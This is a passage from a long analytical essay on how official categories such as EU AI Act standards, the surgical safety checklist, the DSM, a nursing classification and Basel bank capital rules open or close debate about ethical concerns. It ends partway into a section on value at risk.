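An engineer may be willing to question a form that her company's ethics office invented, but she will probably be more cautious about questioning one that follows a standard recognised in law. The EU is creating such standards, and their categories come from seven requirements that an expert group published in 2019. Different people wrote each later version, so readers can see which concerns disappeared and who removed them.

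### Seven requirements and some missing red lines

In 2018, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. In its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, the group called for human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "societal and environmental well-being".

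Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that month about what the group had left out. He and a colleague had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger wrote that the chair, a former president of Nokia, asked him to drop the phrase "non-negotiable", and that industry members then insisted on removing "red lines" too. The final text calls such uses "critical concerns".

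Metzinger's is only one account of the meetings, and he was disappointed, though he still thought the guidelines were the best in the world. If he is right, this was discursive closure by a fairly strict definition, because the group heard a plausible alternative and softened it to keep the tone positive.

The guidelines do say that a system shouldn't go ahead in its current form if a team can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between competing values. They also warn that trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes". In July 2020, after more than 350 participants had tried a draft, the group published a long self-assessment list covering the same seven requirements. Its questions include whether a system could cause workers to lose skills or harm democracy. The categories had hardly changed, but teams now had a checklist to complete. A company could still ignore the list without breaking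 any law.

### What the politicians dropped and restored

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed it in 2024. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver says the Act turns the guidelines' principles into binding requirements. Most of these apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight, and make the systems accurate and secure.

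The final Act mostly dropped societal and environmental well-being. Parliament had wanted a set of general principles, including this one, to apply to every AI system. Instead, the Act lists the guidelines' principles in an introductory passage that creates no duties, and companies may adopt voluntary codes on subjects such as energy use. A company that sells a high-risk system therefore has no general duty to ask whether workers will lose skills, although the self-assessment list had included that question.

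However, the red lines came back in the Act, which bans some kinds of social scoring. It also bans software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Parliament pressed for this ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal. EU law now supports the call-centre worker who objected to having a machine grade her cheerfulness. Further prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026.

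So making ethical categories official doesn't always narrow them. Campaigners could publicly lobby members of Parliament for an outright ban, which is difficult to do through a questionnaire about a particular product. But the bans cover only a few uses, and for the rest the Act mostly regulates how companies build and run a system, leaving them to decide whether to build it.

### From law to harmonised standards

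The Act doesn't say how much bias is too much, or what level of risk is acceptable. The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that would turn the Act's requirements into technical detail. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. The Commission says it reviews each finished standard and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then counts as a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Companies can comply in some other way, but then they have to show that they do.

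According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They then adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the usual final vote, so fewer people had a chance to object.

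The EU also postponed the rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act so that rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286, has gained legal force. It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to control and document its work. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. The European Parliament's timeline, last updated on 21 October, lists the others as still under development. A company can therefore gain a presumption of compliance for how it organises its work, but not yet for how its system treats people.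 This seems to fit Michael Power's view that auditors often checked the system of control instead of the work.

### Two other management standards

Companies could already choose other standards of this kind, such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It asks an organisation to write an AI policy, set its own objectives, assess risks and effects on people, and keep reviewing its progress. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation has done this. The environmental standard ISO 14001 also lets organisations set their own objectives.

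The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" means something different in the standard than in the Act. DIN describes the draft European standard on risk management as "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". If a bank's model wrongly rejects a woman's loan application, the draft therefore covers the risk to her, not to the bank. In this case, officials insisted on a category that was less convenient for companies.

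The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its four parts are govern, map, measure and manage. In the "map" part, a team works out a system's purpose and likely effects, which should tell it enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The framework therefore includes a decision that critics say AI ethics guidance leaves out. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

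Politicians can also try to remove categories. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended deleting the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Bourdieu would call this an attempt to impose an orthodoxy, because the government openly named the subjects it wanted to remove. People would have found it harder to object if a committee had never thought to include climate change.

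### Who sits on the committee

Bourdieu's predictions concern authors' standing and professional control, so it matters who writes the European standards. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes them.

The campaign group behind Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) searched online profiles and found 143 people who said they took part:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
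| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent of those counted. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. These figures depend on who advertises their work online, and consultants have more reason to do that than civil servants. The count is probably incomplete too, because ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people registered for the committee's meeting that November.

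But the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that one of the committee's own groups sent out in March 2025. The Commission didn't say in its reply how many people answered or what "independent" meant.

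The two results may be compatible. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count had all described themselves as independent, the share outside industry would rise from 65 of 143 people (45 per cent) to 89 (62 per cent). So the dispute may be largely about how to classify consultants, who don't have to name their clients publicly.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager.

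On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviewed the content of standards and was working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

### What it costs to take part

An organisation usually has to pay a membership fee to a national standards body before it can join that country's delegation. A company with branches in several countries can join several delegations. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during public consultation, but DIN charged 173.40 euros or more for a copy of the risk management draft (DIN, 2026).

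The time required is probably a bigger burden than the fees. Gornet (2025) interviewed members of JTC 21 for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* and found that experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. Academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money, and were often frustrated. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often began with an empty page and a call for contributions. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said.

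The EU tries to offset this. The European Commission says it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to ETUC, although this money covers standards on every subject. Less powerful groups also hold some important positions. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, whose work includes EN 18286, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness.

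This only partly supports Bourdieu. Large companies have an advantage, but it comes as much from having staff to send as from professional skill. Gornet found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists. The lawyers Bourdieu described were experts on law, whereas engineers on JTC 21 are helping to write rules about rights without being experts on rights.

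Bourdieu's idea of retranslation fits better. The European Commission reviews the standards with its own checklist, checking, among other things, whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether other people could repeat its tests, and whether its requirements concern the product's design and properties. Drafters therefore have reason to put concerns in the neutral, general wording that Bourdieu thought gave rules some of their authority. They can write a test for whether exam-monitoring software recognises dark-skinned students, but would struggle to write one for the objection that nobody should film students in their bedrooms.

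### A market for advice

There are some signs that companies may come to need AI standards specialists, much as Bourdieu's workers came to need lawyers. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on JTC 21, and both firms sell compliance advice. BSI, the British standards body, sells EN 18286. In a July webinar, BSI (2026) said that existing standards didn't match the Act's requirements for quality management. This gives companies that already have a certificate a reason to buy something new.

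Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a standard published in 2026 on the competence of "professional AI ethicists". Nobody has needed a qualification to raise an ethical concern about AI. A company could use this standard to hire better ethics staff, or to discount a warehouse worker's opinion as inexpert. The site also lists a planned checklist for managing AI risks, so engineers may eventually receive the expert group's principles as another checklist.

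Under the Act, most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, which limits the market. Some will hire one anyway to reassure customers. There don't seem to be figures yet on how many do so because of the European standards, and sales material shows only that sellers expect demand.

### Are the categories empty?

All of this assumes that the standards will make real choices about values, but Gornet, who also analysed 436 AI ethics charters, thinks they may not. She argues that the committee has been given a great deal of power to define fairness and is reluctant to use it. In her view, the standards bodies are playing safe by keeping the text general, so that it repeats the charters' principles without specifying how to carry them out.

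Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that standards bodies had usually recorded existing consensus. Because there is little consensus on hard questions about fairness, they expected standards made this way to leave those questions to AI developers or users, while giving everyone a false sense of safety.

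The draft standard on risk management seems to support this. According to DIN's summary, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". For example, if a company's software monitors 50,000 exams a year, the draft doesn't specify whether the company can accept 100 false accusations of cheating a year or only ten. Bank capital rules have similarly allowed large banks to use their own models of risk.

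This leaves debate open inside the company, where somebody has to choose a figure and an engineer can argue that it is too high. But the students aren't there to take part. Once the company has chosen, it can say that it follows a European standard, and a university might reasonably assume that European experts had approved the figure. Laux and his colleagues suggest that standards should require companies to disclose their test results and the choices behind them, so that other people can judge. That would help the university if somebody there read the results.

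In *How Empty Is Trustworthy AI?*, Eugenia Stamboliev and Tim Christiaens analyze the 2019 guidelines using the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a term that unites people with different demands because each group can read its own demands into it. A software company can take "trustworthy" to mean that customers will buy the product, while a civil rights group can take it to mean that the police won't misuse it. After a close reading, Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude that industry's demands dominate the text, which suggests that the guidelines close more debate than they would if the term were simply empty.

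Their argument weakens the case for vague language in the 2015 essay on sustainability. Keeping people asking what a word covers helps only if they can also influence the answer, and most have little influence if one group usually decides what the word means in practice. However, Stamboliev and Christiaens studied the guidelines' wording, not how people used them. An engineer could still use the word "trustworthy" to raise a concern that the guidelines' writers never considered.

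The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring have been postponed until December 2027, which gives researchers a chance to test whether the standards narrow debate. A researcher could record meetings before then and again in 2028, both at companies that make hiring software and at companies whose products fall just outside the high-risk categories. If people at the hiring companies stopped raising concerns that the standards omit, while people at the other companies kept raising them, the standards would be a likely cause. She would have to start soon, because some companies are probably already changing their procedures.

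### Risks outside developers' own frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own categories for the most severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A risk qualified for tracking only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse.

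A chatbot that gradually made millions of lonely people dependent on it could do serious harm, but the harm would be slow, hard to measure and perhaps reversible. An employee who raised it might persuade her colleagues that she was right and still find no threshold in the framework that could stop the release. In Foucault's terms, her concern wouldn't be "within the true" for the framework. Still, the framework's conditions aren't foolish, because a framework that treated every harm as a possible catastrophe would soon be unusable, and a company can deal with other harms through other policies.

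The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. The company removed that category in 2025 and said it would handle the risk elsewhere, for example through its rules for users. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. Two leading companies disagreed about much the same risk within a year, so these categories are evidently not doxa, though the people who could be manipulated had no vote at either company.

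The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models names four severe risks, including harmful manipulation, and also requires the companies that sign it to look for others. This is close to the advice that people using a checklist should look for what it has missed. The requirement is working if companies report new risks as their models change. If most of them report the same four every year, it has probably become a routine, as reporting to the Global Compact can.

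## Where the comparison with medicine holds and fails

People who want AI teams to use ethics checklists often point to surgery, where a one-page checklist is said to have saved many lives. Medicine also has other written standards, such as the manual psychiatrists use to decide who has a mental disorder and the standard list of tasks some nurses use to record their work. These standards have affected discussion in quite different ways, so the comparison with AI ethics depends on which one we choose.

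### A checklist that asks people to speak

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. A surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics or whether anyone has counted the sponges. Others are meant to make people talk. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes any difficult steps, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their concerns.

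The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped to develop the checklist, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2010) that people who had said their names aloud during the introductions were much more likely to speak up later if they saw a problem. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, goes further in a guide that has hospitals consider whether everyone in the room, including observers and equipment sellers, will get to speak before the first cut.

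A nurse who is asked for her concerns isn't interrupting anyone, and she can raise a problem that isn't on the checklist. Practitioners hoped a fairness checklist would do much the same for them. But it matters who asks. In *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist*, an international interview study, a nurse in New Zealand worried about surgeons who rush through the list. She thought a nursing student in the corner who noticed a mistake wouldn't tell "that surgeon".

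### Eight hospitals and a province

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. It compares patients who had surgery before each hospital adopted the checklist with those who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell by almost half.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar comparison in 101 hospitals, made after the provincial government told hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. It found almost no change.

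| Study | Patients or operations, before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, all eight hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Haynes and colleagues, four hospitals in rich countries | 1,898 and 1,980 | 0.9% to 0.6% | 10.3% to 7.1% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The two studies' findings on deaths conflict less than they seem to. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the fall in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. In Ontario, the odds of dying after the checklist was introduced were somewhere between 20 per cent lower and 3 per cent higher, which rules out a halving of deaths but not a modest improvement. About 60 per cent of the Ontario patients also went home the same day, often after procedures such as eye surgery, and few such patients die with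 or without a checklist.

The poorer hospitals had more to gain from the simple checks. Across the eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 per cent. At one hospital it rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The four hospitals in rich countries already gave antibiotics routinely in the operating room, and Ontario's hospitals probably did too.

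Hospitals may also have used the checklist differently. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local leader and a full-time data collector. Staff there may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were interested (the Hawthorne effect). Ontario required no team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations from mid-2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

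In the radio interview, Gawande linked the introductions to a 35 per cent fall in complications and deaths. The eight-hospital study can't support that link, because the researchers couldn't measure how often teams introduced themselves, and antibiotic use improved at the same time.

### What later studies add

Leading researchers from both studies debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). Haynes and Gawande defended the checklist, citing a 39 per cent fall in deaths during a Scottish safety programme that emphasised it. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 per cent in hospitals that completed a training programme but not in the others. Urbach and Dimick replied that hospitals able to complete such a programme probably differ from the rest in many other ways. The only published randomised trial they knew of covered two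 hospitals and found fewer complications but no clear fall in deaths.

More recent reviews haven't settled the matter. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but he rated confidence in each as "critically low". Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 12 apparently include the Ontario study. An earlier review of 25 studies, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found fewer complications in poorer settings but no apparent benefit in developed countries.

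The evidence that the checklist improves communication is somewhat better. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies. Among those that described how teams used the list, it found a clearer benefit for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for patients' health. Even Urbach and Dimick wanted hospitals to keep using the checklist, partly because it involved nurses more. But this evidence doesn't show whether teams became less likely to mention problems that the checklist leaves out.

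Surgical teams often don't say the checklist items aloud. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched recordings of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room. According to the patients' records, staff had completed 89 per cent of the items, but the recordings showed only 47 per cent. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently, though a silent check doesn't help a nurse to speak. The team skipped the entire final stage in nine operations.

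Checklist use can also decline. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital*, which reviewed 760 patient records, reports that teams used the list in 60 per cent of cases while the hospital was introducing it and in 29 per cent later. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, discuss a Belgian study in which more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist. This fits Bourdieu's view that rank affects what happens to an official code, since the people with the most power to make others speak were also the freest to skip the part of the checklist in which others speak.

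### A diagnosis removed by protest and a vote

The American Psychiatric Association has published the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, since 1952. The 1980 edition gave explicit criteria for each disorder, partly because psychiatrists who saw the same patient often disagreed on the diagnosis. A diagnosis of major depression now requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including either low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure.

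A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and 227 combinations qualify. Two people can therefore have the same diagnosis and share only one symptom, while someone with four severe symptoms doesn't qualify. Clinicians also still disagree when they use the criteria. In trials for the 2013 edition of the DSM, pairs of clinicians interviewed the same patients separately, and their agreement on major depression scored 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

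American insurers usually want a diagnosis before they pay for therapy. The DSM includes marital conflict, but not as a disorder, and many insurers won't pay to treat it. A therapist who wants to help a couple may therefore record that one of them is depressed. In a survey published in 1988, Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins found that clinical social workers reported frequent deliberate misdiagnosis, often so that insurers would pay. This retranslation is perhaps harmless to discussion, since the couple can still spend the hour talking about their marriage. But the partner diagnosed with depression may have trouble later if another insurer sees the record.

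Researchers have used the DSM's categories too, because funders and journals expected them to. If "depression" covers several illnesses, a drug that cures one of them may look weak in a trial that includes patients with the others. In 2013, Thomas Insel, the director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories because they were based on symptoms rather than causes. The manual's authority over researchers had depended partly on their funders, so a funder could reduce it.

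The first two editions of the DSM classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. A gay man who told his psychiatrist that he was healthy might hear that he was in denial. His objection then counted as a symptom, a particularly effective form of what Deetz called disqualification. In 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study in which experts looked at personality tests from 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men and couldn't tell which were which, but the second edition, published in 1968, still listed homosexuality as a disorder.

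From 1970, gay activists disrupted meetings of the American Psychiatric Association. At the 1972 meeting, a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, spoke in a mask as "Dr. H. Anonymous" because he feared for his career. Robert Spitzer, who sat on the committee responsible for the terms in the association's diagnostic manual, met some of the activists and arranged for them to address the committee. He came to argue that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly caused distress or impaired a person's ability to function, and many gay people had neither problem. The association's board voted in December 1973 to remove homosexuality from the manual. Opponents demanded a vote of the whole membership, and in 1974, 58 per cent of those who voted supported the board.

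Bourdieu's prediction about restatement fits this case fairly well. The activists complained that psychiatrists had no business calling them sick, and the complaint succeeded once a psychiatrist had restated it as a question about distress and functioning. Part of the complaint was lost in the restatement. The association replaced the old diagnosis with one for people who were disturbed by their sexual orientation, and a version of it stayed in the manual until 1987.

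But 16 years before the vote, Hooker had put her evidence in a form psychiatrists respected, and it hadn't been enough. Activists without medical credentials had to interrupt meetings before the committee heard them. Ronald Bayer's history, *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1981), emphasises this political pressure, and the timing supports him. It is harder to say whether the protests would have worked without the research.

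People have also campaigned to have diagnoses added to the manual. Vietnam veterans and sympathetic psychiatrists pressed for one covering the lasting effects of war, and post-traumatic stress disorder appeared in the 1980 edition. The diagnosis gave veterans a recognised name for their condition and a better claim to treatment.

### How nurses listed their own work

American hospitals traditionally included nurses' work in the price of a room. In the late 1980s, nursing researchers at the University of Iowa began to list what nurses do, partly so that hospitals would recognise and pay for it. Their Nursing Interventions Classification, first published in 1992, named 336 interventions, each with a definition and a list of activities a nurse might carry out. Many of the interventions are physical tasks, but others include emotional support and humour. One of the activities listed under humour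 is finding out what sort of jokes the patient likes.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied the nursing classification in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), drawing on work with Stefan Timmermans. They found that its designers had three aims that were hard to combine: to make nurses' work visible, to describe it the same way everywhere so that hospitals could compare it, and to leave nurses in control of how they did it. The more precisely the designers described a task, the more easily a manager could time it or give it to a lower-paid worker. The designers therefore left some of the detail to nurses' judgement.

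Some work also fits badly into a list of separate tasks. While a nurse washes a patient, she may notice that he is breathing differently, calm him down and work out that he is afraid to go home. She could record several interventions, but the record wouldn't show that she did them all at once, or that the washing gave her the chance to do the rest. If the hospital then gave the washing to an untrained assistant, its figures might show no loss.

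Bowker and Star studied mainly the people who built the classification, so their work is better evidence of the designers' choices than of what happened on the wards. Still, even an incomplete list can greatly help people whose work nobody recorded before. An AI ethics checklist could do the same for ethics staff, whose advice often goes unrecorded. They would face the same choice about how much detail to include, because a company that sees "consult affected communities" on a form may finally pay for it or may question why it takes three months.

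Nurses wrote this classification of their own work and could decide what to keep vague. When an AI system times a warehouse worker's toilet breaks, the worker has usually had no part in writing the checklist that the system's developers use.

### How different is surgery?

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack several things that make ethical principles work in medicine, including common aims, duties to the people they affect, and strong professional and legal accountability. His argument about principles also applies to checklists. Each difference is real, but smaller than it looks when we consider medicine as a whole.

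A checklist can help people achieve an aim they share, but it can't create one. Everyone in an operating room wants the patient to survive, and nobody will defend leaving a sponge inside her. By contrast, a company that sells exam-monitoring software wants students to be watched, and some of the students don't want to be.

Surgeons don't always agree on whether an operation is worth doing, and the surgical checklist doesn't cover that question. The team uses it to confirm that the patient has consented, after the decision to operate has been made. Critics complain of the same omission in AI ethics guidance, but it is less worrying in surgery because the question has already come up elsewhere. The patient has usually discussed the operation with a surgeon, could have asked for a second opinion and can still say no. A student who must sit a monitored exam or fail the course has no such choice,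 and the developers of the monitoring software may never have met to discuss whether to build it. A checklist can therefore leave out a question fairly safely if somebody else has a real duty to ask it.

Surgery is also a bounded task, with one patient, a beginning and an end, whereas a company may sell the same model to a hospital and an insurer and change it every month. But psychiatry and nursing are less bounded, because a patient may need care for decades. Some AI tasks are also quite narrow. For example, a team can test in a week whether a speech recogniser works for people with a Scottish accent.

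Outcomes matter more to whether a standard closes debate. Ontario recorded deaths after surgery, so Urbach and colleagues could question a checklist that hospitals around the world had already adopted. They didn't need permission from its writers, who had to answer with numbers of their own. The US Forest Service never examined whether its fire orders saved lives, so its critics had no comparable evidence. Countable outcomes give people who doubt a standard a way to challenge it, though the later surgical studies make clear that they don't end the argument.

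No measured outcome can settle what the DSM should count as an illness. Doctors can count suicides or days in hospital, but those figures can't show whether homosexuality is an illness. The 1973 vote to remove it from the manual greatly reduced the number of people classed as having a mental disorder without changing anyone's health. AI ethics includes some questions that measurement can answer and some that it can't. A university can count the students its software falsely accuses of cheating, but no count can settle whether it should film students in their bedrooms.

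Surgeons and nurses need a licence and have duties to the patient that don't come from their employer. A nurse who objects during an operation can appeal to her profession's code, and a hospital that punishes her may have to explain itself to a regulator. Most AI engineers need no licence. They can join a professional body with a code of ethics, but they can ignore the code and keep working. So an engineer who raises a concern that her company's checklist omits has less to appeal to.

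But a professional duty helps only if the profession recognises the problem. Before 1973, many psychiatrists thought they were fulfilling their duties to gay patients by trying to cure them. Fryer was a licensed doctor and still wore a mask. Duties to patients may protect someone who points out a mistake better than someone who says the whole profession is mistaken.

### The closest medical standard

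AI ethics checklists look like the surgical checklist, but most of their categories are more like those of the DSM. A committee has to decide what counts as unfair or harmful, and reasonable people disagree with its choices. They can't settle the disagreement by measuring something like a death rate. The resemblance to the DSM is strongest where a category has consequences outside the team, as a diagnosis does for an insurer. A voluntary worksheet has few such consequences, but a harmonised standard that gives a company a presumption of legal compliance has many more.

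Individual items can still work as they do in surgery. "Test the system on dark-skinned faces" is closer to "count the sponges" than to a diagnosis, because the team can do it, check the result and learn whether errors fell. Success with such items doesn't justify the rest of the list. Someone defending a question about fairness metrics can look for evidence from a trial, but someone who thinks the list has the wrong idea of fairness will probably have to argue with its writers, as the activists did.

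The activists at least knew where to take their objection, because one association published the manual, met every year and could put the question to its members. A student who objects to monitoring software might first have to find out which checklist the developers used and who wrote it. The author might turn out to be the company's own ethics office, which holds no public meetings and has no members to vote.

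## Where the comparison with finance holds and fails

Since the 1970s, central banks and bank supervisors from a group of mostly rich countries have met in Basel, Switzerland, to agree on common rules, so bankers who dislike an official category know where to complain. In 1988 the group sorted bank loans into a few official classes of risk. About 100 countries adopted these classes, and the financial crisis of 2008 exposed faults in the system that grew out of them. Finance therefore offers a rare chance to see how people use simple categories over decades, and whether a disaster makes them argue about the categories again.

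### Eight for a company, four for a home

A bank's capital is, roughly, money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If a bank has lent 100 and has 8 of capital, it can lose 5 and still repay its depositors. If it loses 12, the capital is gone and somebody else has to cover the remaining 4.

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually known as the Basel Accord, set a minimum for the capital banks had to hold. A bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight and needed capital worth at least 8 per cent of the weighted total.

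| Who borrows 100 | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| A company | 100% | 8 |
| A household, with its home as security | 50% | 4 |
| A bank in an OECD country | 20% | 1.6 |
| The government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 |
| Another government, in foreign currency | 100% | 8 |

A bank with 8 million of capital could lend 100 million to companies, 200 million to home buyers, or as much as it liked to OECD governments.

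Each class contained very different risks. A loan to a supermarket chain with a century of profits required 8% capital, and so did a loan to a restaurant about to close. Lending 100 million to one company required the same capital as lending 100,000 to each of a thousand companies, although a single bankruptcy could wipe out the first loan. GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals* points out that Greece, Mexico, South Korea and the Czech Republic all had a risk weight of zero despite very different credit ratings.

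The Committee knew the weights were crude. It wrote that they were no substitute for commercial judgement and that capital ratios alone "may provide a misleading guide to relative strength". It also left most risks other than default, including changes in interest rates, for later work. IBM gave a similar warning about its fairness metrics, and in both cases people could read the warning and still rely on the numbers.

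The special treatment of OECD governments came out of a consultation in which the Committee asked whether banks should treat all foreign governments alike or favour a trusted group of countries. Banks in the Committee's member countries overwhelmingly preferred a trusted group. *International banking regulation* reports one critic's complaint that the Committee drafted the Accord behind closed doors without the countries of the Global South. Algeria, Hong Kong and Singapore were among those that objected later. A foreign bank could need 8 dollars of capital to lend the Algerian government 100 dollars, but none to lend the same amount to Greece.

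### How banks used the categories

*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviews more than 130 research papers on the effects of the 1988 Basel Accord. The review, by a working group of the Basel Committee, reports that large banks' average capital rose from 9.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Investors may have prompted some of this increase, but the rules probably made weak banks safer at first.

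Over time, banks learned to exploit the classes. One method was cherry-picking, or making riskier loans within a class. If a solid company pays 6 per cent interest and a shaky one pays 8 per cent, a bank that lends 100 to the shaky company earns an extra 2 a year on the same 8 of capital. As long as the company repays, this adds 25 percentage points to the bank's return on that capital.

Another method was securitisation, in which a bank sells loans to a separate company that raises the money from investors. Under the American version of the rules, a bank that sold loans of 100 and promised to cover the first 3 of any losses needed 3 of capital, instead of the 8 it had needed for the loans. If losses on such loans rarely exceeded 2, the bank kept nearly all the risk with less than half the capital. By March 1998, the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of securitised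 loans outstanding, not counting mortgages.

Banks had other reasons to securitise loans. Jackson and colleagues found no reliable evidence on whether the rules made banks take more risk overall. *Credit Card Securitization and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2003) found that banks that securitised loans still set their capital according to how risky the market thought they were, and concluded that policymakers' worries were overstated.

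This history is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim about closure, in which an omitted concern no longer occurs to anyone. A banker who chose the shaky company because it required no extra capital had noticed what the weight left out, but had no reason to mention it. An engineer who discovers that rejecting more men will improve a fairness ratio might keep quiet for the same reason.

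A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2017) describes a cycle in which each new set of capital rules led banks to find new ways round it, and regulators responded with more rules. The rules' categories produced plenty of argument, as Foucault would expect, but much of it was about where to set their boundaries.

### The days that value at risk leaves out

Banks also buy and sell shares, bonds and currencies, whose prices change every day. To measure how much they could lose from these changes, many use value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a given small share of days. If a bank's one-day 99 per cent value at risk is 10 million, it expects to lose more than 10 million on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses on those days would be.

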